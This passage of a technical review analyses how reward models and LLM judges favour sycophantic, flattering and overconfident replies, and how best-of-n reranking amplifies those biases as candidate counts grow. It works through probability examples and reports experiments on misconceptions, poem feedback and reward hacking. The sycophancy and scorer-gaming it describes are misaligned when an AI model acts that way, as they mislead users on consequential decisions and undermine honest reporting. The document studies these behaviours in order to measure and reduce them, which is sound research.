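Preference for flattery depended on the type of scorer. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the rewritten response validated the user's view without excessive flattery. People chose this more agreeable version about half the time, reward models slightly less often, and judges about 75–85% of the time. Replacing one of these reward models with one of these judges could therefore have increased flattery. The judges were told only to choose the better response, so different instructions might have changed the result.

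The reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. If people choose the agreeable version half the time, a scorer whose choices are unrelated to theirs will disagree with them on 50%. The reward models were therefore not much better than chance at picking the conversations in which people would welcome the extra warmth. A reranker has to get this right because it makes a separate choice for each prompt.

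The direction of a bias can also change from one generation of scorers to the next. *One Bias After Another* tested length bias on school maths problems by pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. DeBERTa picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. With padding, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Its developers had curated the training data to remove the earlier preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A chatbot that used the AllenAI model as its reranker might give users answers that are too short, and sometimes wrong.

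### Confidence and hedging

A scorer that scores "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" higher than "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" may be rewarding certainty or penalizing doubt. To tell which, researchers also need to score the plain statement "It's Nouakchott".

The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* scored plain statements higher than even confident ones, so it did not reward added certainty for its own sake. It scored only the opening words of replies, such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, so the scores reflect phrasing alone.

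Human raters' choices show the same pattern more weakly. Across several public preference datasets, words of certainty appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, while hedges appeared in 4.47% and 5.02%, respectively. When the researchers compared pairs directly, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with added certainty.

Plain statements may do well because people already hear them as confident. In a separate experiment, 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of a chatbot's answer. They chose to rely on the answer about 90% of the time, whether it began plainly or with words of certainty such as "I'm certain". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

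In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score out of ten to the end of each reply and explained the scale to the scorer. When two copies of a reply differed only in this number, the scorers consistently favoured the copy with the higher one, whether the benchmark labelled the reply good or bad. When a good reply had a low number and a bad reply had a high one, the bad reply scored higher much more often than it did without the numbers. No test compared a reply that had a number with an identical copy that had none, so the scorers could equally have been rewarding high confidence or penalising stated doubt.

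*One Bias After Another* tested the effect of hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. DeBERTa picked correct answers at about the rate of chance even without the hedge, so its small drop is not a sign of quality.

The researchers also added the hedge to wrong answers, where doubt is appropriate and should raise the score. On multiple-choice maths questions, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher between 0.7% and 5.6% of the time. The models penalized expressions of doubt whether or not the doubt was justified. The one clear exception was the AllenAI model, which favoured hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time on a set of factual questions.

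There is strong evidence that approval scorers penalize hedging, but weak evidence that they reward stated certainty. The bias against hedging is harmless in the soup example, but it would do harm if a user asked whether a mole looked dangerous and the honest answer was that nobody could tell from a description.

### How raters' choices become a bias in the score

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a reward model will learn to favour agreement. Take a prompt x from a mistaken user, an agreeing reply y₁ and a correcting reply y₀. Let P(y₁ ≻ y₀) be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. The mixed-pair bias statistic converts this probability to log-odds and averages over all such pairs, weighting each reply by how often the base model would write it:

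B(x) = average of log[ P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ ≻ y₀)) ]

A pair contributes 0 to the statistic if raters split evenly, 0.41 if 60% of them prefer agreement, and 2.20 if 90% do. The statistic uses only pairs with one flattering reply and one corrective reply, because a comparison of two flattering replies doesn't show how raters weigh flattery against correction.

Their Theorem 4 covers an ideal case, in which the scorer has unlimited data and flexibility and raters' choices fit the formula used in training. The reward tilt is then positive exactly when B(x) is positive. The proof is short. Training pushes the scorer's predicted probability for each pair, σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), towards the true probability P(y₁ ≻ y₀). Once the two match, the difference between the scores must equal the log-odds:

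r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = log[ P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ ≻ y₀)) ]

Averaging both sides over all mixed pairs gives the reward tilt on the left and B(x) on the right, so a perfectly trained scorer reproduces its raters' bias in full. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of rater would only measure the bias more precisely.

It may seem that the tilt must be positive whenever raters usually prefer agreement, but this is false. Suppose that four in five agreeing replies to the soup plan are moderately encouraging, and each beats the correction in 65% of comparisons. The fifth urges the user to mortgage the house, and wins only 5%. Agreeing replies then win 53% of comparisons overall. The log-odds are 0.62 for the moderate replies and −2.94 for the reckless one, so

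B = 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94 ≈ −0.09

and the tilt slightly favours correction. A few crushing defeats outweigh many narrow wins, because log-odds have no limit as a probability approaches zero.

Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible no matter how large the majority favoring agreement is. In practice, it can happen only when that majority is modest. If agreeing replies won 99% of comparisons, the few that lost would have to lose at odds too extreme for any realistic number of ratings to reveal.

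A negative tilt is also less reassuring for a reranker than it sounds. In the example, the moderately encouraging replies still score 0.62 above the correction, so a reranker would pick one of them whenever the batch contained one, regardless of the reckless reply's very low score.

Real scorers do not fit their raters perfectly. Theorem 5 allows for this by subtracting an error term:

reward tilt ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

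Here ε is the scorer's average error in predicting raters' choices on mixed pairs, and both the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they all lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points gives an error term of 0.22, which is the size of B(x) when raters prefer agreement about 55% of the time. A small bias among raters therefore doesn't guarantee a biased scorer. The scorer's own errors could cancel the bias or make it worse.

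*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives evidence that scorers add biases of their own. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data, raters chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. Yet when the researchers isolated jargon in counterfactual pairs, people clearly disliked it. This is probably because jargon in ordinary replies often comes with expertise, which raters do value. A scorer can't easily separate the two, so it may reward both. Averaged over the five features studied, the correlation between having the feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

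Agreement could mislead a scorer in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that users' claims are often valid, so raters can reward agreement for good reasons while the scorer learns that agreement is good in general. The scorer would then be biased even if every rater preferred responses that correct false claims to responses that agree with them.

A judge's instructions can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They turned these into scoring instructions and used the judge's scores to train a small model. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized the values than when they suppressed them. The effect was small even though the values were chosen to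 produce it, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, the result suggests that an engineer who asks a judge to reward supportive replies should check how it scores replies when the user is wrong.

### Rating replies to one's own prompts

Raters might favour agreement because they think it is kinder to the user or because they share the user's belief. People who type a mistaken claim usually believe it, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a scorer will be more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the replies. They did not test this, but it is relevant to any reranker trained on thumbs, hearts or retries, since those come from the users who wrote the prompts.

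Independent raters can also favor sycophantic replies. In another part of the misconception study, Sharma and colleagues showed pairs of replies to crowdworkers who had not stated the misconception and could not look anything up. The crowdworkers tended to prefer a reply that corrected the misconception and explained why over a sycophantic one, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. A stranger may share a popular misconception or fail to spot a well-argued falsehood. If the conjecture is right, the difference between users and strangers should be larger for personal matters than for popular misconceptions, which strangers often hold too.

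The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared offer some indirect evidence. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, collects votes from real users, whereas hh-rlhf uses crowdworkers playing the part of users. Community Alignment, designed for studying differences in values, uses annotators in five countries. Across all claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, 10.6 in hh-rlhf and 1.5 in Community Alignment. This doesn't fit the conjecture especially well, since the real users favoured agreement no more than the crowdworkers did.

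The results for particular kinds of claim fit it better. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. As the stakes of the claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf. People may well want agreement most when they have a serious problem of their own.

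But the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions to raters and the models that wrote the replies, and any of these could explain the contrast. Some of the narrower categories may contain little more than a hundred comparisons. The data are reason to take the conjecture seriously but do not confirm it.

There is even less evidence from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI lists a new training signal based on these ratings as one likely contributor to the sycophancy of its 2025 ChatGPT update, and says that such feedback can favour agreeable replies. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with independent raters. A proper test would have users and strangers rate the same pairs of replies to the users' own mistaken prompts, then calculate B(x) separately for each group.

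## How does a small bias grow with the number of candidates?

With a single draft, a scorer's bias cannot affect the user, because there is no choice to make. Each additional draft is another chance for the bias to change which draft is selected. For best-of-n, the exact size of the effect follows from basic probability and depends only on how the scorer ranks the drafts.

### Which drafts win

A reply's quantile, U, is the share of the base model's drafts for the same prompt that score no higher than it does. A reply with a quantile of 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of those drafts. If no two drafts have the same score, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

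A draft at quantile u wins if all n − 1 others land below it. Each of them does so with probability u, so the draft wins with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n drafts could be the one at u, so selection multiplies the frequency of such replies by

n·u^(n−1).

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the same formula differently. The probability that all n drafts fall at or below u is u^n, and its derivative with respect to u is n·u^(n−1).

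The table shows how quickly selection narrows to the top of the score range as the number of candidates grows. With four candidates, the highest-scoring replies are four times as common as they would be without selection, and a median reply is half as common (4 × 0.5³). With sixteen, a median reply is about 2,000 times rarer than it would be without selection.

| | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
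| Drafts that become more common | Top 37% | Top 17% | Top 6% |
| Where half of the winners come from | Top 16% | Top 4% | Top 1% |
| Chance that the winner outscores a fresh draft | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| KL divergence from the base model, in nats | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 |

The highest-scoring of n drafts has an n/(n + 1) chance of outscoring a fresh draft. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains this by imagining n + 1 drafts, one of which is the fresh one. Each is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draft beats the other n with probability 1/(n + 1). The winner's average quantile is also n/(n + 1), as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes. Both figures describe the scorer's own ranking, so a 98% win rate does not mean that users would prefer the winner 98% of the time.

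The KL divergence is the average, over the replies that win, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed their frequency. Taking the logarithm of n·u^(n−1) gives log n + (n − 1)·log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 64 this comes to 3.17 nats. Since e^3.17 is about 24, the replies users receive are typically about 24 times as common as they were among the drafts. The formula doesn't depend on the scorer, so one that favoured corrections would move replies just as far from the base model as one that favoured agreement. KL divergence therefore measures the strength of selection but not its direction.

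Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The same is true of n/(n + 1). Both can be too high because a model may write the same reply twice. If a model has only two possible replies and writes each half the time, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, even with a million drafts. The formula was well above the true value for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", to which a model has few different answers. It is close when repeats are unlikely, as with long replies to a business plan.

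Ties between different drafts also weaken selection. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows that the share of drafts tied for the top score limits the divergence. If a tenth of drafts share that score, the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

Judges often tie, giving the same score to different replies. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored replies to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs of replies to the same prompt. On a separate set of pairs, asking GPT-5 which reply was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Its choices then captured 61.2% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved, up from 21.1%. However, when a judge rarely ties, any bias it has gets more chances to decide the winner.

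### From drafts to traits

To find out what selection does to agreement, give each reply a number g that measures the trait. It could be 1 for replies that endorse the user's mistake and 0 for replies that correct it, or a grade for how warmly the reply praises the user. Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in its average:

average g among winners − average g among drafts = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

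The covariance, Cov, of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here it is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to have higher U^(n−1).

Selection multiplies the frequency of each reply by n·U^(n−1), so the average of g among winners is n times the average of g·U^(n−1) among drafts. Since U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, U^(n−1) averages 1/n, so the average of g among drafts equals n times the average of g times the average of U^(n−1). Subtracting this from the average among winners leaves n times the covariance of g and U^(n−1). The theorem is exact if no two drafts tie for the top score.

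For a yes/no trait the formula becomes easier to read. If a share p of drafts agree with the user, then

change in the share that agree = n · p(1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀),

where M₁ is the average of U^(n−1) among agreeing drafts and M₀ is its average among correcting ones. Agreement grows if M₁ is larger. With two candidates, U^(n−1) is just U, so the comparison is between average quantiles. With 64 it is between averages of U^63. A draft at the 90th percentile then counts for about a thousandth as much as one at the very top, so the best few percent of each group settle the comparison.

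### A trait that comes in degrees

Suppose that among the drafts for one prompt, a trait that varies by degree, such as praise or warmth, follows a bell curve, as does the score, and the two have a correlation of ρ. A draft that scores z standard deviations above average then has, on average, ρz standard deviations more of the trait. The average z of the highest-scoring of n drafts is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, so picking that draft shifts the trait by ρ times that maximum on average. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same formula for the gain in quality when a judge picks from several candidates.

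A correlation of 0.2 is weak, since the trait then accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores.

| Candidates | Expected maximum | Shift in the trait (standard deviations) | Winners that match the top 5% of drafts for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 7.3% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 9.5% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.47 | 11.6% |

With 64 candidates, the average winner has about as much of the trait as a draft at the 68th percentile. Few users would notice that in a single conversation. The last column is more worrying for a company that serves millions of people, because replies as gushing as the top 5% of drafts become more than twice as common, even though the scorer barely responds to gushing.

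The shift from a small bias grows slowly because an extra candidate rarely wins. Adding a fifth candidate changes the winner one time in five, and adding a 65th changes it one time in 65. Doubling the number of candidates changes the winner half the time, whatever the starting number. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves that the expected maximum is at most √(2 log n). It takes about 32 candidates to double the shift that four produce, and roughly 30,000 to double it again.

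Chai's live test fits this pattern. Going from eight candidates to sixteen lengthened conversations by 91% as much as going from four to eight did. The expected maximum rises by 0.39 from four to eight and by 0.34 from eight to sixteen, which is 87% as much. Chai's margins of error are too wide for this to be a strict test.

The correlation that matters is the one among drafts for a single prompt. Across all of Landesberg's prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. Within prompts it was only 0.27, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good replies. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, choosing drafts by GPT-5's scores would achieve 27% of the possible improvement, the same fraction as the within-prompt correlation. It achieved 21%, and the many tied scores probably explain much of the shortfall. Engineers who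 want to predict how much a reranker will increase flattery should likewise measure the correlation between flattery and score within each prompt.

### Endorsing the soup plan or correcting it

Endorsing a mistake is closer to a yes-or-no property. Suppose the base model endorses the soup plan in 20% of its drafts and corrects it in the rest. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for corrections and between 0.2 and 1.2 for endorsements. With this reward tilt of 0.2, an endorsement outscores a correction 68% of the time.

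The 16% of drafts that score below 0.2 are all corrections. From 0.2 to 1, a fifth of the drafts at every score are endorsements. The 4% of drafts that score above 1 are all endorsements.

If at least one draft scores above 1, the winner is an endorsement. That happens with probability 1 − 0.96^n. Otherwise every draft scores below 1, and the winner is an endorsement a fifth of the time, except when the whole batch scores below 0.2. Adding these together gives

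share of winners that endorse the plan = 1 − 0.8·0.96^n − 0.2·0.16^n.

This comes to 20% with 1 draft, 32% with 4, 58% with 16, 84% with 40 and 94% with 64. A user whose chatbot picks from 40 drafts instead of 4 would hear that the plan is sound more than twice as often.

Shapira and colleagues' formula gives the same answer. At n = 4, U³ averages 0.40 among endorsements and 0.21 among corrections, so the change is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.19, or 12 percentage points.

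The final figure of 94% depends heavily on the example's artificial rule that no correction can score above 1. Real scores rarely have such a sharp cutoff. If both kinds of reply had bell-shaped scores, with the same gap relative to their spread, endorsements would make up roughly 32% of winners at n = 4, 44% at n = 16 and 54% at n = 64. The two versions agree at n = 4 but differ by 40 percentage points at n = 64, although the base model and the average bias are the same in both. A scorer's average bias is therefore not enough to predict how often endorsements will win in a large batch.

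### When agreement rises and then falls

Agreement keeps growing in both versions, but it doesn't have to. Suppose half of the drafts endorse the plan, and each of these scores 1. The other half correct it. Of these corrections, 5% are superb, perhaps because they work out a price at which the business would make money, and score 2. The rest score 0.

An endorsement now wins if no draft scores 2 and at least one scores 1. Superb corrections are 2.5% of all drafts, and ordinary corrections are 47.5%. The chance that no draft scores 2 is 0.975^n, and the chance that every draft scores 0 is 0.475^n, so

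share of winners that endorse the plan = 0.975^n − 0.475^n.

Endorsements make up 50% of drafts, but 85% of winners at n = 4, 67% at n = 16 and 20% at n = 64. A small batch usually contains only endorsements and mediocre corrections, and the endorsements score higher. A large batch usually also contains a superb correction, which scores higher than either. Drafts tie only with others of the same kind, so how ties are broken doesn't affect these percentages.

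By the same arithmetic, a reranker can reduce sycophancy with a few candidates and increase it with many. Suppose half of the drafts are corrections that score 1, and the other half are endorsements, of which 5% are charming enough to score 2 and the rest score 0. The chance that the reranker selects an endorsement falls from 50% with one draft to 15% with 4, then rises to 33% with 16 and 80% with 64. A company that tested this reranker with 4 candidates would conclude that it reduces sycophancy, and would be wrong if it later moved to 64.

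*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true quality of the selected reply can change as the number of candidates, n, grows: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise. The same patterns can occur for agreement. The paper's theorem allows at most one turning point, whatever the true quality looks like, but this is too strong. If endorsements fill the score quantiles from 0.4 to 0.8 and the top 1%, they make up 41% of drafts. Their share of winners rises to 50% at n = 2, falls to 18% at n = 16 and rises again to 47% at n = 64, so the curve turns twice.

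In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) plot the average quality of drafts at each score quantile. They prove that, as n grows, the average quality of the best-of-n pick changes direction no more often than this plot does. The same argument applies to agreement. If endorsements become steadily more common towards the top of the score range, more candidates always mean more endorsements. If they become more common and then less common, agreement can rise and then fall as n grows, as it does when superb corrections occupy the top 2.5%.

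### Why the top of the range decides

In the example with superb corrections, endorsements have an average score of 1 and corrections an average of 0.1, so the tilt is 0.9 in favour of agreement. If the superb corrections scored 100 instead of 2, the corrections' average would rise to 5 and the tilt would become −4, strongly in favour of correction. The order of the drafts would stay the same, so the reranker would make the same choices at every n. The tilt can change sign without affecting selection because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores.

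Average quantiles don't have this problem. They fully determine what happens with two candidates but become less informative as n grows. Gui and colleagues show that adding another candidate changes the result mainly through replies near the quantile 1 − 1/n. With four candidates, that is around the 75th percentile, which an ordinary test of the scorer would cover well, but with 64 it is above the 98th.

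If two scorers rank drafts in the same order except within the top 1%, their results can differ by at most 3.9 percentage points with four candidates, but by as much as 47 points with 64. When averaged over ordinary drafts, a fault confined to the top 1% can change the rate of agreement at a given score rank in no more than one draft in a hundred, so a benchmark that compares typical pairs of replies would probably miss it.

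Endorsements can also be overrepresented among the highest-scoring drafts simply because their scores vary more. Suppose corrections have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Endorsements make up 20% of drafts and have a lower mean of −0.5 but a larger standard deviation of 1.5. Among drafts that score 1, only 14% are endorsements. The share is 23% at a score of 2, 50% at 3 and 85% at 4. Corrections score higher on average and usually win in a small batch, but the winner of a large enough batch will usually be an endorsement. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for reply quality. If a scorer's errors follow bell curves that are widest for poor replies, then best-of-n selection with a large enough n gives worse replies than picking at random.

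Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, 65 combinations in all. In six of them, the top eighth of replies by score were correct less often than the average reply to the same prompt. All six involved the same set of programming problems. This is reassuring about correctness on such tasks, but a scorer that recognizes correct code can still favour flattering advice. Shapira and colleagues found that the average tilt towards agreement, despite its theoretical faults, predicted whether best-of-n increased or reduced sycophancy.

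### No more than n times as common

However biased the scorer, no kind of reply can become more than n times as common among winners as it was among drafts, because the factor n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n.

A more direct argument covers ties as well. Users can receive a certain kind of reply only if at least one of the n drafts is of that kind. If the kind makes up a share p of drafts, the chance of this is

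1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is never more than np. A kind of flattery that appears in 1% of drafts can therefore reach at most 3.9% of winners with four candidates, 14.9% with sixteen and 47.4% with 64. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, the ability of best-of-n to find a rare reply that exploits the scorer depends on how rare the reply is and how many drafts it searches. This gives some protection when the base model seldom flatters.

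A scorer reaches the limit only if it ranks every reply of that kind above all others. In the example where 20% of drafts endorse the soup plan, the limit at n = 4 is 59%. The actual figure is 32% because many endorsements score lower than a correction.

The limit also applies to the scorer's mistakes. Sriraman and Block use it to show that a scorer that puts 1% of pairs of ordinary drafts in the wrong order can be wrong in at most n% of comparisons between a winner and an ordinary draft. With sixteen candidates that is 16%, so a scorer that looks 99% accurate in testing could be much less accurate on the replies it selects. As with flattery, this worst case occurs only if the mistakes concern replies that the scorer ranks near the top.

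Selection can multiply a draft's frequency by at most n, so the logarithm of that factor is at most log n. This limit is also the extreme case of a family of bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). When drafts neither repeat nor tie, the KL divergence of the selected drafts from the original distribution is always less than 1 nat below log n. Most winners therefore come from the part of the score range where selection multiplies frequencies by a large fraction of n.

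Selection can make low-scoring kinds of reply rare even when they are common among the drafts. Corrections of the soup plan made up 80% of drafts but only 6% of winners at n = 64, even though the scorer scored many corrections above many endorsements. If it had scored every correction below every endorsement, a user would see a correction only when all n drafts were corrections. The probability of that is 0.8^n, which is 41% with four candidates and 2.8% with sixteen.

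## Do experiments find more flattery and agreement as n rises?

In experiments, sycophancy has risen with n for some scorers and some kinds of request, and fallen for others. Only a few have varied n and measured sycophancy, and most of those stop at 32 candidates. Several plot their main finding as a curve without giving the numbers, so the direction of a change is usually clearer than its size.

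Researchers can save computation in these experiments by generating only the largest batch, say 32 replies per prompt. For any smaller n, they can pick the best of n replies drawn at random from that batch. But a batch of 32 gives only one winner at n = 32, so the results are least certain at the largest n, where they matter most.

### Opinions, facts and misnamed poets

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues drew 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only for helpfulness, and selected among them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. They measured three kinds of sycophancy.

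| Kind | What the user does | What the researchers measured | As n rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Asks for comments on an argument and says they like or dislike it | How much more positive the comments were for a liked argument than for a disliked one | Rose |
| Answer | Asks a factual question and tentatively suggests an answer | How far the suggestion changed the chatbot's accuracy | Fell |
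| Mimicry | Asks about a famous poem and names the wrong poet | How often the reply repeated the wrong name without giving the right one | Fell |

The split makes sense if the scorer rewards several things at once, as Sharma and colleagues suggest. Its training data included hh-rlhf, where crowdworkers' choices favoured both truthful replies and replies that matched the user's beliefs. When a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, no reply can do both, and this scorer seems to have given truth more weight. When a user asks for comments on an argument they like, there is no single right answer, so truthfulness separates the replies less and agreement can affect the score more. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

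In the soup plan, the margin on each bowl is a matter of fact, while the plan's overall quality is a matter of opinion. As n grows, selection might favour the correction more strongly if the scorer accounts for the arithmetic, but less strongly if it responds mainly to the tone of the feedback.

The feedback measure also covers more than flattery. It compares comments on arguments the user likes with comments on arguments the user dislikes, so it rises if the chatbot gets warmer about the liked arguments or harsher about the disliked ones. Both changes are sycophantic, but only the warmer comments are flattering.

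Sharma and colleagues repeated the selection with the same reward model, but placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asks for accuracy over agreement and the assistant promises to provide it. On all three measures, the selected replies were less sycophantic with this exchange than without it. The drafts came from the same model in both cases, so less sycophantic replies must often have been available when selection without the exchange produced a sycophantic one.

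Whether best-of-n "increases sycophancy" therefore depends on the comparison. For wrong answers and misnamed poets, drafts chosen by the ordinary scorer were less sycophantic than a single random draft, but more sycophantic than drafts chosen by the same scorer with a reminder to value truth.

### 4,096 drafts from a model told to be sycophantic

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues prompted the same version of Claude 1.3 to write sycophantic replies and drew 4,096 for each of the 266 misconceptions. They then used Claude 2 to check whether the winning reply clearly refuted the misconception.

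Selection with the Claude 2 reward model made sycophantic replies less common overall. This is unsurprising, because the replies came from a model instructed to be sycophantic, so the rate had little room to rise. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic. An ideal scorer, which picks a truthful reply whenever the batch contains one, would have reduced this to about 25%.

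The ideal scorer fails only when none of the 4,096 drafts is truthful. If one draft in a thousand were truthful, a batch of this size would contain at least one truthful draft 98% of the time, so truthful drafts must have been extremely rare for the misconceptions where the ideal scorer failed. The batch contained a truthful draft for the other 75% of the hardest misconceptions, but the Claude 2 reward model selected one for only about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. It therefore selected an untruthful draft in roughly two-thirds of the cases where a truthful one was available.

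Some of those truthful drafts may have lost because they were poorly written. A model told to be sycophantic may produce a truthful reply only by accident, and that reply could be curt or muddled. The ideal scorer would pick it anyway, but a reward model also responds to writing quality.

The figures also come from a small and somewhat doubtful set of claims. Sharma and colleagues divided the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, so the hardest level has only about 33. One is "learning foreign languages improves your critical thinking", which many informed people would not call a misconception, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their items may be true. The experiment is best read as a stress test. It shows that a scorer that usually rates truthful drafts higher can still pick an untruthful one from a very large batch, but not how often this would happen with ordinary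 drafts.

Selecting among a faulty model's responses can also make its sycophancy worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment on models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. They sampled several responses per prompt, picked the best with a recent Skywork reward model, and trained the faulty model on those responses. This tended to weaken some of the other faults but consistently amplified sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues' test could have had the opposite result because it used a different scorer, because it used different starting models, or because it served the selected responses instead of training on them.

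### One chatbot, two scorers

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, studied feedback sycophancy because it was the only kind that had increased under best-of-n in 2023 experiments. They mainly wanted to test a scorer that penalizes sycophancy, but they also ran two open reward models without the penalty.

The chatbot, OpenChat-3.5, commented on each poem when the user gave no opinion, when the user said they really liked it, and when the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments written after the user gave an opinion were more positive than those written when the user gave none. The positivity gap is the share of poems that got a more positive comment when the user said they liked them, minus the share that did when the user said they disliked them. A chatbot that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap of about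 zero.

A chatbot's feedback can depend heavily on the user's opinion before any reranking. Starling-LM, a model trained from OpenChat-3.5, commented more positively on 70% of poems when the user liked them and on 7% when the user disliked them, a gap of 63 points.

Papadatos and Freedman then had each reward model choose among up to 32 replies from OpenChat-3.5. As n rose, the gap widened with UltraRM, tested on 300 poems, but clearly narrowed with Starling-RM, tested on 100. The chatbot, task and range of n were the same, so the difference most likely came from the reward models.

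One possible reason is the training data. UltraRM learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, and Starling-RM only from AI preferences. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have escaped the human bias towards agreement, but they also note that the language model behind the AI preferences was itself sycophantic. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also chose the more agreeable reply considerably more often than people did. Replacing human raters with a language model could therefore just as easily have made the scorer more sycophantic.

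Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that Starling-RM, with 7 billion parameters to UltraRM's 13 billion, may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy, especially if its training data rewarded truthfulness more obviously. This is doubtful, because DeBERTa, a far smaller reward model, favoured answers that agreed with mistaken users more often than any other scorer in *One Bias After Another*. A small scorer can therefore reward agreement, whether or not it learned to do so in training.

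UltraRM and Starling-RM also started from different language models and learned from different prompts, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. A better test would train two copies of the same reward model on the same pairs of replies, one with labels from people and the other with labels from a language model.

The measurements are also noisy. In a check on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict in 17.5% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two comments. To correct for this, they asked in both orders and averaged the results, which doubled the number of queries. The UltraRM experiment alone cost about $300 in fees, which limited how many poems and scorers they could test.

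### Predicting the direction for each prompt

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward tilt could predict if agreement would rise or fall with n for a given scorer and prompt. They had found that the tilt was positive, favouring agreement, on about 30–40% of prompts. They split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-n on each group. As n rose, the share of selected responses that agreed with the user increased for prompts with a positive tilt and decreased for those with a negative tilt.

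This is partly true by construction, because the same reward model produced the tilt and picked the winners. The prediction could still have failed, because the tilt compares average scores, while selection with a large n depends on the highest-scoring drafts. It could also have failed because Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt on replies that one model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, then ran best-of-n on replies that a different model wrote without those instructions. The tilt still predicted the direction, so it seems to reflect something about the scorer and the prompt that carries over from one reply-writing model to another.

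The result also shows how an average can mislead. Suppose that 40% of single drafts agree with a mistaken user. With a larger n, the share rises to 60% on the 35% of prompts with a positive tilt and falls to 20% on the rest. The overall rate drops to 34%, and a company might conclude that its reranker reduces sycophancy, even though users would see agreement 1.5 times as often on the prompts with a positive tilt. Sharma and colleagues averaged over many questions, so the fall in answer sycophancy they found could conceal a similar split.

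A single scorer can also behave very differently from one subject to another. *One Bias After Another* reports how often reward models switched to a user's wrong answer on questions they had otherwise scored correctly. The AllenAI model switched on 75.6% of school maths questions but only 26.5% of those in PlausibleQA, a factual set. Selection with this scorer would probably push towards agreement on maths questions and away from it on factual ones, so two teams testing it on different questions could reach opposite conclusions.

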